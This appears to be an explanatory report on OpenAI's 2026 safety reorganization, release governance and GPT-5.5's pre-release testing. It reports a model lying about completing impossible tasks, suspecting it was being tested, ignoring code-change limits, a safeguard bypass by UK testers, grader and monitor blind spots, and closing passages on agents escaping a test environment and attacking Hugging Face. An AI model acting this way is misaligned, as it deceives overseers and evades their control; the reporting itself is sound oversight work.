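Altman also claimed that things were "moving faster than many of us expected". OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is one way to check whether the technology itself was speeding up. Loss, the log-perplexity that Pachocki published in November, measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen.

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to the record and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left for each token. Perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Four years of progress at the old rate would take about seven months at the new one.

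The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws predict the opposite. In those laws, loss approaches a floor as compute grows:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *A* and *b* are positive constants. Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the loss above *E*, so the improvements get smaller. If a company increases compute at a steady rate, its loss should fall more and more slowly. A sevenfold acceleration implies that OpenAI expanded its training much faster than before, found better methods, or both.

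Spud's loss alone would not have justified Altman's claim that things were moving faster than expected. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier, so in April 2026 OpenAI's public models showed no net improvement on its best score from February 2025. The acceleration is clear only in later models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra. Altman may have seen early results from those models when he wrote to staff.

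gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that makes the acceleration less dramatic. The post argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Spud then brought together the research that had piled up in the meantime, much as Brockman had described it. With its technical problems solved, OpenAI could use a large stock of unused compute for several bigger runs in quick succession. The post puts about five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a major run of three or four months. If this is right, part of the acceleration was catching up, and progress should slow once the backlog is gone. The post presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming to have proved it. A continued fall at the same rate through 2027 would count against it.

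The measurement may also exaggerate the change. thezvi noted a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the software that divides text into tokens. The new one has about twice as many possible tokens and usually splits a text into fewer of them, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate the earlier rate of progress, between GPT-4 and its successors. But a tokenizer change in 2024 could not have caused the steep fall in 2026.

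*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3. They had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, so loss did not reflect one of the largest improvements of recent years.

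Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress does not show up in loss. Open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models still improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautioned that the result might not hold for companies like OpenAI. If it does, a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining would mean a much smaller acceleration in what the models can do, because pretraining accounts for only about half of the progress.

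### Were the models' abilities improving faster?

Benchmarks also show an acceleration, but an earlier and smaller one. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three, around the time companies introduced reasoning models and began using much more reinforcement learning. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that reinforcement learning had not focused on conditions like these. Progress may therefore have sped up most on the kinds of tasks companies train for.

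This acceleration dates mainly from 2024, and the pace looks fairly steady in the year before Altman's message. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best public score rose from about 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August, and to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in early March 2026. The rate was about 15 points a year in both periods. The scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points, which could hide a modest change of pace but not a sevenfold one.

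The blogger nostalgebraist went further in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The comment argued that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. In this view, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later and then took the lead, so the industry's pace did not double twice. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with the research. The cause matters for future progress because a new training method may give a single boost, while AI that improves AI research could give repeated ones. The available data are too sparse to decide between the two explanations.

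### What had people expected?

Progress can beat expectations without accelerating if people expected too little. Altman's statement was about expectations, so earlier forecasts are the fairest test of it.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated the pace. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure by July.

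Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing the hype. Yet he expected AI to score only 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. On this measure, Altman was right when he told staff that things were moving faster than expected. GPT-5.4 had already scored 47.6% on the test's first three tiers when it came out in early March, nearly three weeks before he wrote to them.

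Some forecasters had expected even faster progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a rapid path to superintelligence. By July their preliminary estimate was 75%. Even that pace was far faster than most people had forecast.

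Todd found that AI company leaders had also been slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders predicted for the next six months would take 6 to 18 months. Whether Altman was right therefore depends on whom he meant by "many of us". The record supports him if he meant the public, professional forecasters or most AI researchers. It is less clear that he was right if he meant OpenAI's leadership, because his peers across the industry had expected things to move a little faster than they did. OpenAI has not published its staff's forecasts from before March 2026, so there is no way to check whether its employees were surprised.

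## Who oversaw safety at OpenAI before and after the change?

Before March 24, 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, reported directly to Altman. Afterwards he reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the security teams reported to Greg Brockman. Altman stopped managing these teams, but OpenAI's written policy still gave the chief executive the final decision on releasing a model. The company does not appear to have announced that he passed that decision to anyone else.

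### The managers

| Teams | Chain of managers before March 24 | Chain of managers after March 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Heidecke, then Altman | Heidecke, then Chen, then Altman |
| Security | Probably Dane Stuckey, then Altman | Probably Stuckey, then Brockman, then Altman |

Altman wrote in May 2025 that Safety Systems would continue to report to him. That August, Heath, then at The Verge, listed the five people he expected to report directly to Altman: Brockman, Chen, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, consumer hardware chief Peter Welinder, and Heidecke. Chen and Heidecke were therefore at the same level until March 2026, when Chen became Heidecke's boss.

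Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024 after Lilian Weng left, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. He worked under Chen for less than four months. He left in July, and OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

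The reporting line for security is harder to reconstruct because Heath's list included no security chief. Storyboard18 reported that Matt Knight, OpenAI's first security hire and later its head of security, announced on January 26, 2026, that he was leaving. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reported that Stuckey, the chief information security officer, had come from the data analytics company Palantir to work alongside Knight. Knight's departure probably left Stuckey as the most senior security manager, but no published account of the reorganization appears to name the person whose boss changed.

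The Information reported that Altman gave up direct oversight of security, which implies that the security chief was reporting to him by March. That arrangement may have begun only when Knight left, or Heath's list may have been incomplete.

### Earlier reorganizations

OpenAI had dissolved three groups with safety-related work in the two years before Altman's announcement:

- Superalignment worked on how to control AI smarter than humans. It ended in May 2024, the month its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, recalled a report by Fortune that the team never got the compute OpenAI had promised it.
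- AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and other departments absorbed the staff.
- Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people, explained OpenAI's goals to staff and the public. OpenAI disbanded it on February 11, 2026, and made its leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. The company called this routine restructuring, according to Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.

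The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks, also changed leaders repeatedly. In July 2024 the company moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 to become, in his words, an "intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness in December 2025.

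No published account mentions OpenAI dissolving a safety team or moving Heidecke's staff to other departments in the March reorganization.

### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, sets the formal rules for releasing a model. The second version, dated April 15, 2025, was apparently still in force in March 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, found that OpenAI's safety page featured that version until an update in August.

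Under the framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles smaller harms under other policies. The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance. It also applies when OpenAI changes how it offers an existing model in a way that makes the earlier assessment out of date, for example by publishing the weights.

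**Testing.** Staff first run automated tests of dangerous abilities. Each test has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use its most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

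The testers compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the 2025 update overall but criticized the company for dropping its promise to also test versions fine-tuned to be better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

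The advisory group then judges whether the model has reached High or Critical capability in any of three categories. The group considers test scores but is not bound by them.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
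| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

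A High rating in any category requires stronger security controls. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A Critical rating applies even to a model the company never plans to release. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done.

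The March reorganization divided this work between two executives. Brockman's security teams were responsible for protecting a High model from theft, while Chen's safety teams tested it and built safeguards against misuse. No manager below Altman had authority over both groups.

When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The framework covers two sources of danger. A malicious user might get the model's help with an attack, which OpenAI could guard against by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, or giving access only to trusted customers. A misaligned model might also cause harm on its own initiative. To rule that out, OpenAI could show that the model cannot act alone for long enough to cause such harm, or that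 monitors would reliably stop it.

OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must confirm the rival's release, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and announce the change. Its remaining safeguards must still be stronger than the rival's.

After reading both reports, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

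AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that the advisory group has existed since the framework's first version in December 2023. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes the group's decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months, but did not publish the other members' names. Agarwal's first year would have ended around February 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether she was still chair when Altman reorganized the company.

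### Who makes the final decision?

An appendix to the framework gives "OpenAI Leadership" the final decision on whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. It defines OpenAI Leadership as "the CEO or a person designated by them". The advisory group cannot stop a release by withholding its recommendation, because leadership may decide without it.

Altman could therefore transfer the safety teams to Chen and keep the decision about releases. The framework does not name a delegate. Neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on its legal obligations, which refers readers to the same appendix. But the rules do not require the company to publish a delegation, so Altman could have made one privately. Without evidence that he did, it is most reasonable to assume that the decision on GPT-5.5 was still his.

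Suppose tests show that a new model has reached High capability in cybersecurity. The advisory group finds the misuse safeguards too weak and recommends two more weeks of work. Under the framework, OpenAI cannot release a High model without sufficient safeguards, but Altman makes the final decision inside the company on whether they are sufficient. He can accept the delay or decide that the existing safeguards are good enough. The advisory group cannot overrule him, but the board can.

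The reorganization still affected how Altman would learn about such a disagreement. Under the framework, the advisory group's recommendations go to him or his delegate regardless of who manages the testers. But Heidecke's informal warnings and requests for more staff would now normally go through Chen. The framework makes the chief executive or his delegate responsible for giving safety work enough resources, but Chen would probably make many of the everyday decisions about money, people and compute.

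Altman also kept his power over the advisory group, because leadership appoints its members and chair. If he had named Chen as his delegate, Chen would have run research, managed the safety testers, appointed the advisory group and approved releases.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee supervises these decisions. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike left, and Altman led it with fellow directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. He therefore helped oversee decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. Leike had just accused the company of neglecting safety, and Fortune (2024) observed that Altman's role on the committee could attract scrutiny.

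Five senior employees also belonged to the original committee, including Mądry, Weng, Knight and Pachocki. By March 2026 only Pachocki still had a similar job at OpenAI.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and board member, would chair the committee, and that Altman was no longer on it. A spokesperson later declined to tell Obsolete why Altman had left. He stopped taking part in board-level safety oversight 18 months before he gave up direct management of the safety teams.

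Under the framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay them. However, the framework does not require the committee to approve each model in advance. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee has ever stopped a release.

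The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring on conditions. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee remains part of the nonprofit's board and can order further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own rules would allow the release. Kolter may observe the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

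The March reorganization left these powers intact because they did not depend on who managed Heidecke. But the committee relies on OpenAI's staff for much of its information, and after March the people who tested the models worked for the executive in charge of building them. Employees can also approach the committee directly. When OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their protest in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and the advisory group because both had "oversight responsibility for safety".

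### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) called the law's requirements the first of their kind in the United States. Large AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. The law lets each company choose its own managers and reporting lines, so moving the safety teams under Chen was not in itself a violation.

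An early dispute under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. Altman said it was the first to reach High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without keeping safety commitments that had become legally binding (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law and told Fortune that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous.

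The framework's cybersecurity entry requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a High model on a large scale inside the company. But the entry's description of the danger refers to models that combine hacking ability with the ability to act alone for long periods, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies to every High model or only to those with both abilities. OpenAI's leadership has the last word on such questions internally. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can also sue the company if its conduct does not match its published framework.

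Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign four jobs: overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. In it, a head of research may manage the risks, but the executive who monitors that work must not also run research or product development. Under this arrangement, Chen could have managed the risks but could not have been the executive monitoring that work. Companies may divide the jobs differently to suit their structure.

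OpenAI explained how it meets both sets of rules in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on May 28, two months after the reorganization. It uses a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, covering single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes.

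The document does not name Altman, Chen or Brockman, or specify which executive monitors the risks. It lists who can propose changes to it, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer. OpenAI's lawyers manage the updates and present important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

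## How was Spud tested before release?

OpenAI and at least five outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI rated the model's abilities High in biology and cybersecurity. It also found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in coding work, nearly always in minor ways. The outside testing was broader than what OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, but the UK government's testers could not confirm that the final cybersecurity safeguards worked.

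### From the memo to the release

Few of the tests have public dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Altman tells staff that Spud's pretraining is complete and that the safety teams will report to Chen |
| April 2 | SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gets access to a pre-release version and later tests a second one |
| April 9 | SecureBio's access ends |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying users and publishes the system card |
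| April 24 | OpenAI opens the model to developers and adds their safeguards to the system card |

SecureBio's test dates confirm that OpenAI had a usable model by early April. The tests ended two weeks before the release. OpenAI kept changing the model in that time, so the released version differed slightly from the versions SecureBio tested. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

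Some of the work began before the reorganization. OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that outside experts had been helping it develop and test the cybersecurity safeguards "for months". Its own staff used a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5 for coding. The nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model on real work, which helps find practical faults but does not replace tests designed to reveal dangerous abilities.

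The system card names four other outside testers:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested biology and cybersecurity.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested cybersecurity abilities and the safeguards against their misuse.
- Irregular, a security company, tested cybersecurity abilities.
- Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage.

CAISI and UK AISI each received a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to release, and another that refused fewer requests. The second version matters because a refusal can hide what a model can do.

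### Biology and chemistry: High

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in this category, as it had GPT-5.4. It focused its tests on biology because biological threats could do more damage than chemical ones.

GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments, but worse than a panel of experts at correcting published laboratory procedures. It had little ability to predict which designed proteins would work. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. Pro's higher score supports OpenAI's decision to test it separately in some areas.

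SecureBio found stronger evidence of expert knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's practical virology test and was the first OpenAI model to outscore every human expert who had taken it, although experts often answered only some of the questions. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. They found the model's scientific reasoning impressive, but caught it misreading a paper and defending the mistake until someone pointed it out.

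Scores like these do not necessarily mean that a model can help someone in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) discusses, in an appendix, a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a laboratory. Only 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5, which it had been treating as High, had not reached that level, but it kept the rating for its later, more capable models.

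CAISI's results also suggest that the High rating for GPT-5.5 was cautious. CAISI found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to help without the usual refusals. But this finding is not conclusive, because CAISI studied help for experts, while the High threshold is about people with basic training.

### Cybersecurity: High, but below Critical

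The evidence of improvement was clearer in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated computer networks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the score doesn't measure how reliably it succeeds.

Irregular found a similar improvement on its long tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 at least once, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and its average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. Each success also cost much less. Irregular concluded that the model could significantly help a beginner or moderately skilled attacker but still lacked some skills needed for real operations.

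UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it, and the best result for any model was three in ten. The institute thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once it had access to them. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and GPT-5.5 failed a separate test involving an industrial control system.

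On the institute's expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% within five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 percentage points, so this comparison alone does not prove that GPT-5.5 was better, but together with the other results it makes a real improvement very likely. CAISI's experts, however, described only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

To check whether GPT-5.5 warranted a Critical rating, OpenAI had it look for serious flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model searched for days and found some credible weaknesses, but never produced a complete, working attack. It was poor at judging which findings deserved more effort. OpenAI took this as evidence against a Critical rating.

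That evidence may understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5's performance kept improving as it was allowed to generate more tokens, up to the maximum tested, and such an attacker could pay for more.

### AI self-improvement: below High

OpenAI ruled out a High rating in this category because GPT-5.5 could not match a good mid-career research engineer. One test used 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4's, and it became less reliable as the problems got longer.

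Another test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score among the models compared, at only 5.8%. However, GPT-5.5 improved at machine learning competitions, where the goal is well defined and a model can check its progress. The contrast suggests that diagnosing an unexplained failure was still the harder part of research for these models.

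### Did the safeguards hold?

To prevent misuse in cybersecurity, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful requests and added a monitor to block dangerous answers. The company could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it reserved some advanced uses for security professionals whose identities it had verified.

UK AISI found a way past these protections after six hours of expert work. The method worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check the final setup before OpenAI released the model.

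OpenAI had other evidence from outside experts it hired to try to defeat the safeguards. It reported that the final setup blocked all the serious, verified failures they had found. This shows that OpenAI had dealt with known problems, but a fresh attempt by UK AISI would have better tested whether a skilled attacker could find new ones.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient, based on an internal version of the evidence in the system card. OpenAI does not appear to have published when the group did so, or whether its members knew that UK AISI could not finish its check.

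The biological safeguards performed similarly. Persistent experts could get the model to give prohibited answers, but a separate filter caught the relevant cases. SecureBio tested the model with the biological content filters switched off, so its results describe the model without one of the product's main protections. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards resisted deliberate attempts to bypass them.

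SecureBio's report is somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's summary of it. Both say the model usually refused to give detailed practical help with dangerous requests, but SecureBio added that the refusals were not always firm and that some still contained useful parts of an answer. OpenAI left out those two points but included SecureBio's conclusion that the model's potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

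### Replaying OpenAI's coding sessions

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 would misbehave when nobody was trying to misuse it. The company took records of its own staff using AI agents for coding, cut each one off at a chosen point, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 continue from there. Both models therefore faced the same situations, drawn from real work.

Letting the models act on OpenAI's real systems would have been risky, so another program simulated the responses of the tools they used. OpenAI checked the simulation by asking GPT-5.4 to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the real session 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

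An automated grader then classified the last part of each continued session and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4, with 4 being the most severe. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehavior was low severity. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

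Severity 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases, or one in 10,000, for both models, and severity 4 never occurred. That rate is low for an individual user, but a company whose agents did a million comparable tasks could expect about 100 severity 3 cases. The results also depend on whether the grader recognizes serious misbehavior.

OpenAI measured this using cases it already knew to be bad:

| Known cases | Share the grader caught |
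|---|---|
| Two sets of sabotage tests | 100.0% and 99.1% rated as misbehavior |
| 21 real internal sessions that OpenAI had labeled severity 3 | 97.6% rated 3 or higher |
| 63 real sessions on the border of severity 3 | 69% rated 3 or higher, and 98.2% rated 2 or higher |

These are good results for familiar kinds of misbehavior, although 21 sessions is a small sample. If OpenAI found those sessions with a similar grader, the sample would also leave out behavior such graders tend to miss.

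OpenAI estimated how the grader would handle new types of misbehavior by removing the description of one type at a time from its instructions and running it again. The grader still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3 or higher. Because OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed sessions rated 3 or 4, they might never have seen more than half of the serious cases of an unfamiliar type. OpenAI was developing extra checks to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for reviewers.

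The replay is good evidence that GPT-5.5 was not much more dangerous than GPT-5.4 in ordinary coding work at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about rare or unfamiliar behavior, and it does not directly measure how the model would act for customers, whose work may be quite different.

### Deception and other behavior

Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 did clearly worse than GPT-5.4 on one test. When given an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did not deceive in any of Apollo's other tests of this kind.

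Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not deliberately underperform in a set of tests where doing badly would help it reach a goal. However, in 52% of the relevant cases in one related test, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. It may have performed honestly because it thought it was being observed. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially greater risk than earlier models of catastrophic harm through hidden scheming.

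OpenAI can look for such scheming by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, provided the model cannot easily disguise it. When instructed to control how they wrote very long reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.3% of the time. The difference matters little, and such low rates are a reason to trust this kind of monitoring.

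The everyday safety tests also gave mixed results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was better at undoing its own changes without damaging a user's files. But its failure rate against known attacks that hide instructions in material from connected apps rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, a large increase for a model meant to work on its own with people's email and documents. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unsafe responses rose from 2.3% to 6.3%.

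### Comparison with GPT-5.4 and Claude

OpenAI reported more kinds of testing for GPT-5.5 than it had for GPT-5.4 in March.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators named in the system card | Irregular and Apollo Research | Irregular, Apollo Research, SecureBio, CAISI and UK AISI |
| Replay of ChatGPT conversations | Yes, as a pilot | Yes |
| Replay of internal coding sessions | None reported | Yes |
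| Long search for flaws in real software | None reported | Yes |
| Safety tests of the Pro version | None reported | Some |

OpenAI had published a system card for the standard version of GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 Pro. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post written after GPT-5.4 came out, criticized this omission, arguing that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. It said the problem went back at least to o3-pro, an earlier model. OpenAI's separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro covered only some areas, but they were an improvement.

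The length of testing is harder to compare because OpenAI gave no dates for GPT-5.4's outside tests. For a rough comparison with an older model, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, while SecureBio got access to GPT-5.5 three weeks before release. The two groups do different work, so the one-week difference does not show that OpenAI had cut testing time.

The list of GPT-5.5's outside testers does not include METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR added GPT-5.4 on April 10, five weeks after its release, but listed GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured. Each measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and METR attributed the gaps in its coverage to limited capacity. There is no sign that OpenAI refused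 access. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI even gave METR information about incidents inside the company, according to METR (2026).

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Spud's closest competitor, ran to 232 pages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. OpenAI's system card for Spud was a little over 40 pages. Anthropic's was longer partly because it included capability benchmarks, which OpenAI put in its announcement, and an assessment of the model's welfare.

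The number of outside testers is a better basis for comparison than the number of pages. An earlier Anthropic system card, apparently for Claude Opus 4.6, lists three outside groups that tested the model's behavior: UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named only Apollo as an outside tester of behavior. OpenAI's outside testing was stronger on biology and cybersecurity than on whether the model could be trusted.

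### Did the new reporting line affect the testing?

Nothing in the published record shows that moving the safety teams under Chen weakened the testing of GPT-5.5. OpenAI named more outside evaluators than it had for GPT-5.4, added new tests and published several unflattering results, which is evidence against the reorganization having caused an immediate, visible cut in safety work.

It does not show that the reorganization helped, either. GPT-5.5 was better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.4, which was reason enough to test it more. Much of the preparation probably happened while Heidecke still reported to Altman, since building tests and arranging access for outside groups takes time. A new manager could not have changed most of that in thirty days.

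If Altman's withdrawal from safety oversight affected Spud's testing, it most likely affected UK AISI's unfinished check. A safety team with more influence might have persuaded OpenAI to fix the configuration problem and wait for the institute to test again. But the public does not know whether anyone asked for a delay, how long it would have lasted, or whether Altman would have agreed to it when he still oversaw safety directly. The GPT-5.4 system card, which dates from that period, does not mention any UK AISI test.

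A system card is also the wrong kind of document for detecting this effect, because it reports the tests that a company ran and chose to publish. A change of manager would first affect which tests staff propose, how much compute they get and whether they feel able to object to a release date. Detecting those changes would require internal records from several releases before and after March 24, such as requests for more time and the replies to them.

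## What happened to safety and security at OpenAI afterwards?

In July 2026, OpenAI added another layer of management between Altman and its safety teams. It also disclosed that month that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. It then slowed its most advanced training, and later agreed to let outside assessors work inside OpenAI. Altman does not appear to have taken back direct management of safety or security. The March reorganization may have made it harder for early warnings to reach the right people, but no published evidence shows that it did. Other causes better explain how the incidents began.

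### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many copies of them as agents and intended most to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note on May 12, less than three weeks after the release of GPT-5.5, asking the others for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents turned an internal system into an unauthorized message board and found ways onto the internet.

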